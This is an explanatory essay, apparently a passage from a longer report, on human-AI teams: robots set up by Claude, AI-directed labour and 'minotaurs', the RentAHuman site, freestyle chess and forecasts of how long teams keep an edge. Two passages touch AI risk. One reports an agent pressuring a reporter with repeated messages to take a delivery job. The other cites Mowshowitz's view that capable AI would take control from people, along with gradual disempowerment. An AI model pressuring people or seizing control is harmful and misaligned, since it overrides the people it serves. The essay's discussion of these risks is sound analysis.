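That task was fetching the ball. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and had it knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had managed to nudge it home after some practice. They could see the ball drift, work out how their last push had caused it, and adjust the next one. The 2025 teams had also failed to write a program that could fetch the ball. A researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded, so the hardware was capable of the task.

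The best arrangement with these models might therefore have been for Claude to set up the robot in minutes and a person to steer it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely program the fetching too, given more time and better supporting software. They describe a pattern in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work. Anthropic has also seen this pattern in cybersecurity. For setting up the robot, the progression took about ten months. It may take longer for work that needs fine control, which these experiments barely tested.

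### Which jobs need hands, advice or neither

Physical jobs differ in how much they still need from people, and often one part of a job needs much more than another.

| Work | What people still contribute |
|---|---|
| Laboratory work, or plumbing in an unfamiliar building | Their hands, for most of the job |
| Steering a robot to move a ball precisely | Continuous control, for now |
| Serving in a shop with humanoid robots | Unknown, because nobody reported the help the robots received |
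| Driving a taxi in a mapped city | Occasional advice, plus cleaning and charging |
| Connecting a robot's sensors and programming it to move | A cable, a first instruction and approvals |

Most physical tasks that machines can do without human hands or advice are small parts of larger jobs. A Waymo car can complete a ride without contacting anyone, and a welding robot in a car factory can repeat one movement on identical parts for a whole shift. But people still have to clean the car and repair the robot.

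Jobs are easier to automate when the same machine can do them many times in similar places, and when it can stop safely if it can't interpret a situation. Driving in a mapped city meets both conditions reasonably well. Data from the same streets can be used to train the software for thousands of cars, and a car that can't interpret a road closure can usually pull over and request help. A surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation, so it needs someone nearby who can take over.

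Plumbing meets the second condition better than the first. A robot fitting a café's drain could turn off the water and wait for advice, and a plumber in another city might see through its camera that the pipe runs behind the wall. But each building is different, and a plumber has to come to the café until the robot has an arm that fits behind the sink and enough sense of touch to tell whether the joint is tight.

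## Does it matter whether the person or the AI is in charge?

A plumber fitting a café's drain might work for an owner who plans the job with an AI's help, or might follow an AI's plan with no say in it. In both cases a person does the physical work, and a person can sign the lease. The need for human labour and signatures is therefore a reason to expect people to stay involved, but not to expect them to make the decisions. Only the first arrangement is a centaur team, made up of the owner and the AI. The second is AI-directed human labour, and it could turn out to be the better way to run a café.

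### The tenfold estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of very rapid growth in physical production, because it requires only better software. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would use the recordings to advise each of them in real time. It would also redesign how whole factories work and adjust large projects as conditions changed.

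Their estimate of a tenfold rise in output multiplies three factors: 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round down.

| Source of extra output | Increase | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
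| More manual workers | 2 times | People move into manual work once AI does their office jobs |

The first factor depends on why the best workers are better. AI could teach a slow bricklayer to do the steps in a better order, but it couldn't give them a stronger back or twenty years of practice. The wage range is also weaker support than it looks, because $26 is twice the lowest wage but only a third more than the middle of the range. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold benefit from AI advice, but the result was also consistent with no benefit. The novices in that trial could ignore the advice, though, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction might make workers better than today's best.

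The second factor probably double-counts some of the first, since a top firm may be productive partly because it employs the best workers. Top firms may also have better machines and products. An AI could copy their schedules into an average factory overnight, but the factory would still have its old machines.

Doubling the number of manual workers wouldn't double output unless they had twice as many tools. In a standard economic formula, output is proportional to labour^(2/3) × capital^(1/3), so doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.6. The new workers would also be beginners.

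With more cautious factors of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6, output would still rise by a factor of 3.6, which would be a very large change. Davidson and Hadshar describe their own figure as rough, and all the evidence comes from differences between today's workers and firms, not from trials of AI management.

Even a true tenfold gain wouldn't show that the AI should be in charge, because a human manager could use the same sensors and advice. In a factory with one manager for every 20 workers, moving the managers to the production line would add only 5% to the manual workforce. Speed is a stronger reason to remove them, because no manager can approve real-time instructions to 20 people. A human in charge would have to set the rules and handle exceptions instead.

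### Reverse centaurs and minotaurs

The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who serves a machine a reverse centaur. In a centaur, a human head directs a stronger body, whereas in a reverse centaur the machine directs the person and sets the pace of work. Doctorow uses the term to criticize how such work treats people, but a warehouse run this way could make its workers miserable and still be very productive.

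In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect the same reversal in war, with AI directing soldiers. They respond to the military analyst Paul Scharre, who argued that teams led by people would outperform soldiers or autonomous weapons alone by combining human judgement with machine speed. They name the AI-led teams after the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body.

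Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. The success of military drones makes this less obvious, because flying avoids most of the difficulty of moving around and handling objects. Machines on land have trouble with mud, snow and rubble, and ships need people to load weapons and service engines. Software can plan routes and rank targets more easily than machines can do this physical work, so it may be easier to replace an officer than a soldier who carries ammunition.

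Sparrow and Henschke also argue that faster fighting leaves people less time to decide, so an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Finally, they cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much once it has proved generally reliable. A soldier whose headset identifies a threat may have no good reason to disagree, because the AI can combine drone and satellite reports that the soldier can't see. Over time, soldiers would come to treat the AI's advice as orders.

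Amazon's warehouses are their best civilian example. The software assigns goods to the locations that minimise collection time, so workers couldn't find a product without it. Lorry drivers also increasingly follow routes set by software, while sensors report their speed and driving.

These examples show that companies find it practical to have software direct people, but not that an AI-led unit would beat a human-led one with the same AI. Sparrow and Henschke cite no trial comparing the two. They acknowledge that machines don't yet outperform people at directing real operations, partly because simulations represent weapons and terrain poorly. Automation bias also isn't universal. The radiologists and kidney specialists in the medical experiments often rejected correct advice, although they had more time to think than a soldier under fire.

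It can be hard to tell who is in charge of an existing system. The American military's C-RAM is a computer-controlled gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human help, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each target. Scharre considers C-RAM a prime example of a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect it is a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to overrule the computer.

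A record with no refusals wouldn't show whether the operator is in charge, since the computer might have been right every time. In a training exercise, the military could include targets that the operator ought to refuse and count how many the operator refuses. A business could use the same kind of test on a manager who approves an AI's decisions.

The answer also depends on who is counted as part of the team. An AI might lead a squad under a human officer, whose government sets the war's aims. Similarly, Mona directed the baristas in Stockholm, but Andon Labs could replace the model that ran Mona.

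Who is in charge might matter even if it didn't affect results. Sparrow and Henschke see merit in the objection that a machine can't respect the people it sends to their deaths, but they point out that human commanders also use soldiers for purposes the soldiers didn't choose.

### How many people have AI agents hired?

Luna and Mona found staff through ordinary job advertisements, with Andon Labs as the employer. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is meant to be quicker. An AI agent can post an errand or book a person through software, and the site holds the payment until someone approves the work.

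Early reports suggested a boom in AI agents hiring people for manual labor. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads and described an agent that helped run a convention and paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found only 303 public listings on 20 February. One listing can ask for hundreds of people to follow a social media account, so the listings together offered 12,049 places for workers, exactly the number of "bounties" shown on the site's home page. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too.

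Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but only two of those had any worker places filled. Other listings had filled places, mostly in social media campaigns, but a filled place doesn't show that anyone finished the job or got paid. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing required, and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

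The German newspaper Die Zeit reported an even lower figure, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a summary by a company that sells AI tools. A researcher had downloaded the site's unprotected internal data. Every profile showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This is hard to reconcile with the beer delivery, unless the booking count left out posted errands or the agent paid some other way.

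By 31 May the site had more listings, but people seem to have posted most of them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from two rival sites combined, and found that 531 had been cancelled. Removing promotional posts and offers of services left 779 tasks. The site labelled the requester as human in 676 of these and as an agent or bot in 72. The labels are unreliable, since in February almost every listing was labelled human, including those posted through software channels.

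Of the 72 agent or bot listings, 75% were for physical action, compared with 45% of the human ones. That would make sense if agents hire people mainly for tasks that require a body, but the 72 listings came from only 20 requester names. YeckehZaare studied the requests, not whether anyone did the work.

The company's figures don't fill this gap. The founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page claims $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks of launch. But the site also sold workers a verification service for $10 a month, so 2,000 subscribers could have produced that revenue without completing a job. The company says it has since run live projects, including data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat. In December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles but did not report how many jobs had been completed.

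There is therefore no reliable total. The site had clearly arranged very little work by late February, and nobody has published evidence of large numbers since. It had plenty of willing workers, with 50,953 applications for the 303 February listings, but too little paid work. Few agents have had the chance to direct people, so the market's slow start is weak evidence about how well AI does it.

### What a person in charge might add

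A person in charge might contribute goals, accountability, local knowledge or other people's trust. There is little evidence for each of these, and much of it supports having a person somewhere in the business rather than in charge of it.

Someone has to decide what the work is for. A café owner might care more about giving the neighbours somewhere to meet than about profit, and realise this only when the AI proposes removing the armchairs. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that market prices both help to calculate how to use resources and reveal what people want. Advanced AI might do the calculating well but struggle to work out what people want, because it would have to model each person from the outside. This is an argument rather than a finding, and an AI can ask the owner about the armchairs. The argument gives the owner a reason to stay available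 for questions, but not to manage the baristas.

Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a person further up the chain of command responsible for an AI's decisions, even if that person didn't make them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's warning that a company could lose all its people without outsiders noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. A person in charge could prevent a mistake instead of leaving an insurer to compensate the victims. But when Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker, it agreed, so that review doesn't show that people improved the decision.

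There is better evidence that people on site have information an AI manager lacks. Mona's baristas, for example, corrected its plans for the eggs and the sandwiches. But they weren't in charge, and a good human manager also has to ask the staff and listen. A company can even arrange the work so that the local knowledge is in the software and the workers rely on it, as Amazon does with its storage system.

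An AI manager can also discourage people from using what they know. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing gig work training AI under software that treated mouse movement as a sign of productivity. Workers who scored below 65% risked losing access to jobs. He began moving the mouse while he read, and stopped accepting tasks with long texts or videos, however well he could do them. This is one worker's account of crude software, and human managers choose bad measures too, but a supervisor in the room would have seen that he was reading.

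People may also trust a person more than an AI. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire on RentAHuman for two days. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers, and when he hesitated, it put him off by sending ten messages in 24 hours. A more tactful agent might have persuaded him. Luna's shop attendant, by contrast, called Luna a decent manager. None of these cases shows whether people dislike AI or just bad management. A fair test would give two similar warehouses the same AI and let a human manager change its instructions at only one of them, without telling the workers which.

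### Could an AI hire these too?

An AI with a budget could buy much of what a person in charge provides. It could pay baristas to report what customers leave on their plates, or send someone to meet the landlord. RentAHuman already invites its customers to "choose who represents you on the ground". It also sells comparisons in which people pick the better of two designs. An AI could learn from these what the café's customers like, but not whether the owner would rather keep the armchairs. The owner's goals are the only thing on the list that the AI can't hire someone else to supply, because it works for the owner.

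An AI can hire a person to use their judgement or only to carry out its instructions. If it hires someone to negotiate a lease, the landlord may offer a lower rent for a longer term. A representative with no authority to accept has to call the AI and wait for an answer. The AI could let the representative decide, but then a person is making that decision.

The same is true of accountability. An AI might hire a kitchen manager to take responsibility for food safety. If the AI can dismiss the manager for closing the kitchen, the manager is mostly there to take the blame. If it can't, the manager is in charge of food safety, even though the AI hired them, and the café again has a centaur team for those decisions.

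## How long would an advantage for teams last?

In chess, human-computer teams outperformed computers alone for roughly a decade, though accounts differ about when that ended. Forecasts for other work range from a "very brief" period in software to ten or twenty years across the economy. How long any advantage lasts may also depend on whether developers build AI to work with people or to replace them.

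### From Kasparov's experiment to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, he played a match with a computer's help. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov writes that he hoped combining the best of person and machine would produce "the highest level of chess ever played". He and his opponent, the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each consulted a computer during their games, a format called Advanced Chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers let both players calculate tactics equally well. No computer played alone, so the match couldn't show whether a team was better than a computer.

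A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the Playchess website did test this. Entrants could use any programs, computers or human advisers. Powerful hardware wasn't enough to win. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and specialised chess hardware, went out early. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a weaker machine then "completely outclassed" the only program still playing without human help.

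The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs rated about 1,700 and 1,400. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2,500. Kasparov concluded that a good process matters more than strength, since he thought weak players with a machine and a good process had beaten both strong computers and strong players with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for such a general lesson. In June 2007, an entrant using the pair's team name, ZackS, finished 54th out of 112 in a similar event.

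### What the amateurs contributed

Cramton and Stephen describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mainly two chess programs, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each difficult move, they chose a few candidates from their own experience or the programs' suggestions. Each player explored different lines, and they compared the most promising ones in both programs. They knew which kinds of position each program tended to misjudge, and tried to look further ahead than the programs could.

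They also did much of the work before the games began. In the final, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of practice games. On move 16, they played a pawn advance he had found in a correspondence game, in which players can spend days on a move. Each move added 15 seconds to a player's clock, and by then they had gained two minutes, while Dobrov had used about six minutes.

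Later in the game, nearly every program recommended a quiet pawn move, but the pair moved their queen instead. They thought this would force Dobrov to put his queen on a worse square. They won, but they played the pawn move on the next turn, so playing it first might have worked just as well.

People could also exploit the predictability of a program playing alone. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, a leading freestyle player, saw another team beat one such program in a particular opening in 2014 and prepared the same opening for his own game against it.

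### When did teams stop winning?

Programs playing alone improved quickly after 2005. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a program running on 32 processors won the qualifying stage of the sixth freestyle tournament. About half of the entrants let a program play by itself, and so did half of the ten who qualified. On that evidence, adding a person didn't improve an entrant's chances of qualifying.

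But teams were ahead again in the 2014 Freestyle Battle, which gave players more time. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds.

| Tournament | How programs did without people |
|---|---|
| First freestyle tournament, June 2005 | The last one left lost to a grandmaster with a weaker machine |
| Second, April 2006 | Took four of the eight places in the final, but a team using Hydra won |
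| Sixth, qualifying stage, June 2007 | Came first and took five of the ten qualifying places |
| Freestyle Battle, first 18 rounds, 2014 | Scored 42.5 points to the teams' 53.5 |

In 2014, teams had a small lead, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Two equally strong sides would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. Teams also played White more often, which is an advantage in chess. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often. Against the program with some of the strongest hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

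In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by computers in computer-only events. He used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to assess the quality of the moves. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of move most often, 85 came from freestyle events. But the freestyle entrants' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes.

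Agreeing with Stockfish more often doesn't necessarily mean playing better, because a team that picks the move several programs recommend will probably agree with another program too. The measure of mistakes may be unfair to teams, because the computers that did best on it had more time per game. Regan's data therefore don't show clearly how far ahead teams were, even in their best years.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), thought the turning point might be close. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, said teams' advantage in chess lasted "barely a decade", in a comment reproduced in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018). Counting from Kasparov's 1998 match, it would have ended in about 2008. If teams really did lead in 2014, it lasted at least 16 years. Gwern thinks it would have been shorter if researchers hadn't lost interest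 in computer chess after Deep Blue. He estimates that it lasted at most a year in the board game Go.

### How programs took over the person's job

According to Nickel, people in 2014 could still help by deciding how long to think, comparing programs, analysing critical lines more deeply and choosing between moves that the programs rated equally. But people needed time to operate the programs, while a program playing alone could calculate continuously, including during its opponent's turn.

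It was also hard to choose which program to trust. In one game, Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but several programs rated the position as a draw, and he accepted that rating. After the game, one program took 80 minutes to show the first sign that the check was promising, while another found the win in three minutes.

Cowen returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), arguing that the person's job had mostly been to choose between programs when they disagreed, and that software can now do this. Google DeepMind researchers combined up to ten AI systems, each trained for a different strategy, into a program that switched to another approach if one failed. It played better than AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program. This shows that the choice doesn't require a person, although the researchers didn't compare the program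 with a person choosing among the same systems.

Some of the remaining human work was clerical, and people made mistakes at it. In the Freestyle Battle, teams had to enter their moves by hand. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists five games in which an error clearly changed the result, and in three of them someone had clicked or typed the wrong move. The organisers of the 2007 tournament had considered making everyone enter moves by hand, partly because automatic play caused technical problems. That rule would have reserved a step for people, keeping someone at every computer without improving the chess.

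### What chess can and can't predict

Chess is most useful as a precedent for work that an AI can practise and check by itself. Programs first took over calculation, then became better at judging positions, and finally learned to choose between other programs. People could use one machine to supervise another, but this didn't protect their role for long. Software development is similar in some ways, because an agent can often run a program and see whether it passes its tests.

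Time limits also mattered. Cowen wrote in 2013 that people had long since stopped adding value in games lasting a minute or less, but still added value in correspondence chess. A person may similarly remain useful for longer on a building permit than in customer support, where someone is waiting for an answer.

But chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal, and every game ends with a clear result. A program can play itself millions of times overnight, whereas an agent can't submit a million permit applications to see which ones an inspector rejects. Opening a café also requires licences and building materials. A reader of Gwern's comment objected that little can be inferred about other work from a game with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess when it suited their argument. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make chess a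 better guide to work such as opening a café.

Another difference is that people can keep playing chess for fun when computers are better at it. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) points out that chess lacks the opportunity costs of most economic activity. A company that keeps a slow person in a process gives up what it could have earned by working faster. This could make the cyborg period shorter in business than in chess. But Kulveit and Hadshar say that global supply chains have already been in a cyborg period for decades, so chess isn't the only precedent.

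### Forecasts for software and the wider economy

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared programming with chess in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He said software's centaur phase "may be very brief".

Programmers may still have work for a while after AI writes all the code. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast with Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with Amodei that going from 90% to 100% of code written by AI greatly increases productivity, because the last 10% is a bottleneck. Engineers can then move on to higher-level tasks, such as deciding what to build, but only until AI does those tasks better too.

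Marmorstein (2026), in *Software's Centaur Era*, expects teams to keep their advantage for a long time, and argues for this with a satirical scene set in 2030. AI has completely replaced knowledge work, so he tells his agent to keep making money. He considers suggesting a problem he finds important or interesting, but if the replacement is complete, any suggestion from him can only reduce his expected profit, so he says nothing and goes off to do odd jobs.

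Complete replacement is less absurd than the scene makes it seem, because something similar happened in chess, where a player's suggestions eventually became more likely to harm a program's game than to help it. A person might also have one useful idea a year without being worth a full-time salary. Marmorstein's argument is stronger for software that someone intends to use, because the user knows things about their own preferences that the agent has to find out.

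Krier's forecast of ten to twenty years, which Mowshowitz reports after asking him to clarify it, covers the whole economy. Krier separately estimates that AI will take five to ten years to reach full capability, longer than its most optimistic supporters expect. The two figures are compatible if physical and institutional bottlenecks keep people useful after AI has most of the necessary skills.

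Mowshowitz agrees that the period might well last ten to twenty years, provided AI doesn't start improving itself very rapidly. His objections concern what happens during and after it:

- Krier assumes that people will still control the economy and benefit from it when AI no longer needs their help. Mowshowitz thinks sufficiently capable AI would by default take control away from people, and quite likely kill everyone.
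- A few people may be enough to remove a bottleneck. Teams could therefore keep their advantage while most workers lost their jobs, and Mowshowitz expects unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of the period.
- Krier expects people to keep finding new problems and developing new tastes. Mowshowitz replies that this creates work for people only if they are useful at the new tasks, and that AI may do those tasks from the start.

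Krier is probably right that people's wants won't run out, but that doesn't answer the last objection. If customers tire of cinnamon buns and want something new, an AI might invent the recipe. The café would still need a baker until a robot could do the baking.

Other economists expect much slower change. Daron Acemoglu, in an essay translated in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), predicts that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He points to speech recognition, where a program on sale in 1997 was already 95% accurate, but consumers got little benefit from the technology for two decades, partly because of a corporate takeover and compatibility problems.

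| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Teams in software | Possibly a very brief period |
| Marmorstein | Teams in software | A long period |
| Krier | Teams across the economy | Ten to twenty years |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Perhaps ten to twenty years, if people keep control and AI doesn't rapidly improve itself |
| Acemoglu | Work that AI can fully replace | Less than 5% in ten years |

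Acemoglu's forecast doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's, because companies might take twenty years to reorganise around an AI that outperforms teams from the start. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. This suggests that any advantage for teams on self-contained digital projects would be short, but it is weak evidence of how quickly companies will change.

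In the earlier permit example, how long the reviewer remains useful depends on how quickly the agent improves. The agent began with an error rate of 2% per step, and the reviewer started to lower the success rate once errors fell below 0.25%. Errors would have to halve three times to reach that level, so if they halved every year, the reviewer would improve the result for three years. But after counting wages and delay, the reviewer stopped being worth hiring at an error rate of about 1.1%, which the agent would reach in ten months. For the reviewer to keep improving the result for ten years, errors would have to halve no faster than once every 40 months. The requirement that the owner sign the lease does not depend on the agent's error rate.

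### Could developers make teams last longer?

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that the length of this period, which these forecasts try to predict, depends partly on what researchers choose to build. They don't oppose all automation, but they think too much research aims to replace people and too little to help them work with AI.

They propose "white-box agents", which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can correct an intermediate step instead of accepting or rejecting the finished product. To show why this matters, they imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs in machine code that people can't read, leaving programmers little to do. In the real world, agents write code that programmers can inspect and change, because public repositories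 gave their developers a huge record of how people build software.

Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record of how people do the work. Unger and Narayanan want developers to collect one, but companies are already collecting such data to automate jobs. A recording of how an architect revises a plan could help an agent explain its own revisions, but it could also help the agent work without the architect.

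They also want agents that respond fast enough for a real conversation. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, working together would turn into delegation. A fast agent would let the architect change direction while the plan was still taking shape.

White-box agents could keep a human reviewer worth including for longer by making review cheaper. In the permit example, an agent with two doubtful steps succeeded 98% of the time alone and 99% with a reviewer who checked only those two. If the agent pointed out those steps, the review might take 24 minutes and cost $24, instead of taking four hours to cover all 20 steps. The higher success rate would be worth about $120, so the review would pay for itself as long as it didn't delay the opening.

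Design also affects what happens when automation fails. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that a tool that tries to automate a task and falls short makes a poor collaborator, because it interferes with the expertise of the person who has to step in. Supervised driving has this problem, since the car does almost everything until the driver suddenly has to take over.

The main objection is that competition favours whatever is cheapest. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect decision-makers to face growing pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to eventually lose out to those who don't. A café owner who likes the idea of collaboration may still choose a cheaper agent if a white-box agent costs more and needs a paid person.

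Unger and Narayanan accept that economic incentives help explain the bias towards automation, but they also blame the culture of computer science. They say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts to automate. This shift could change what developers build if teams do better work for the money, but not if the businesses had just bought agents that weren't good enough yet.

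Acemoglu proposes that governments tax labour and capital at the same rate, so that the tax system doesn't favour machines over workers. He also suggests subsidising demonstration projects and creating markets for data made by experts. These policies could keep people in more jobs, but they would extend teams' performance advantage only if they led to tools that made people more useful.

### Why even a short period could matter for safety

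Kulveit and Hadshar think even a brief cyborg period could be pivotal. Human-AI teams have more power than people had before, and people still have some influence over what the teams do. By then, people will also know more about what very advanced AI looks like, so they can do more useful work on preventing a catastrophe. They will probably also make important decisions about deploying AI then. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

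More power isn't automatically good for safety. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that people could use it to increase inequality or to do dangerous things faster. They think the period when teams have the advantage could be short enough to feel like a crisis, though they don't consider this inevitable. They also think some fields may change much faster than others.

The order in which fields change could therefore matter as much as the length of the period. For example, if AI sped up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, before the rest of AI research, researchers would have better safety methods before they built the most powerful systems. In the opposite order, they might have to control those systems with methods designed for weaker ones. AI that helps people negotiate and coordinate could also reduce the danger if it arrived early enough. Kulveit and Hadshar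 don't think anyone can predict the order well, so they recommend getting better at correcting course.

They also recommend practising now in fields where automation is already advanced. Teams need to learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses, divide the thinking between person and machine, and build suitable software. If the advantage lasted two years, a team that spent one year learning would miss half of that time. But the skills might not transfer to the next model if it fails in different ways.

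A long-lasting advantage for teams in plumbing or permits might help protect people, even though it wouldn't give them more time to do alignment research. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and governments have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on taxes from plumbers and architects has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If it could collect nearly all its revenue from companies run by AI, that reason would be weaker, even if the law still required a human signature on every lease.
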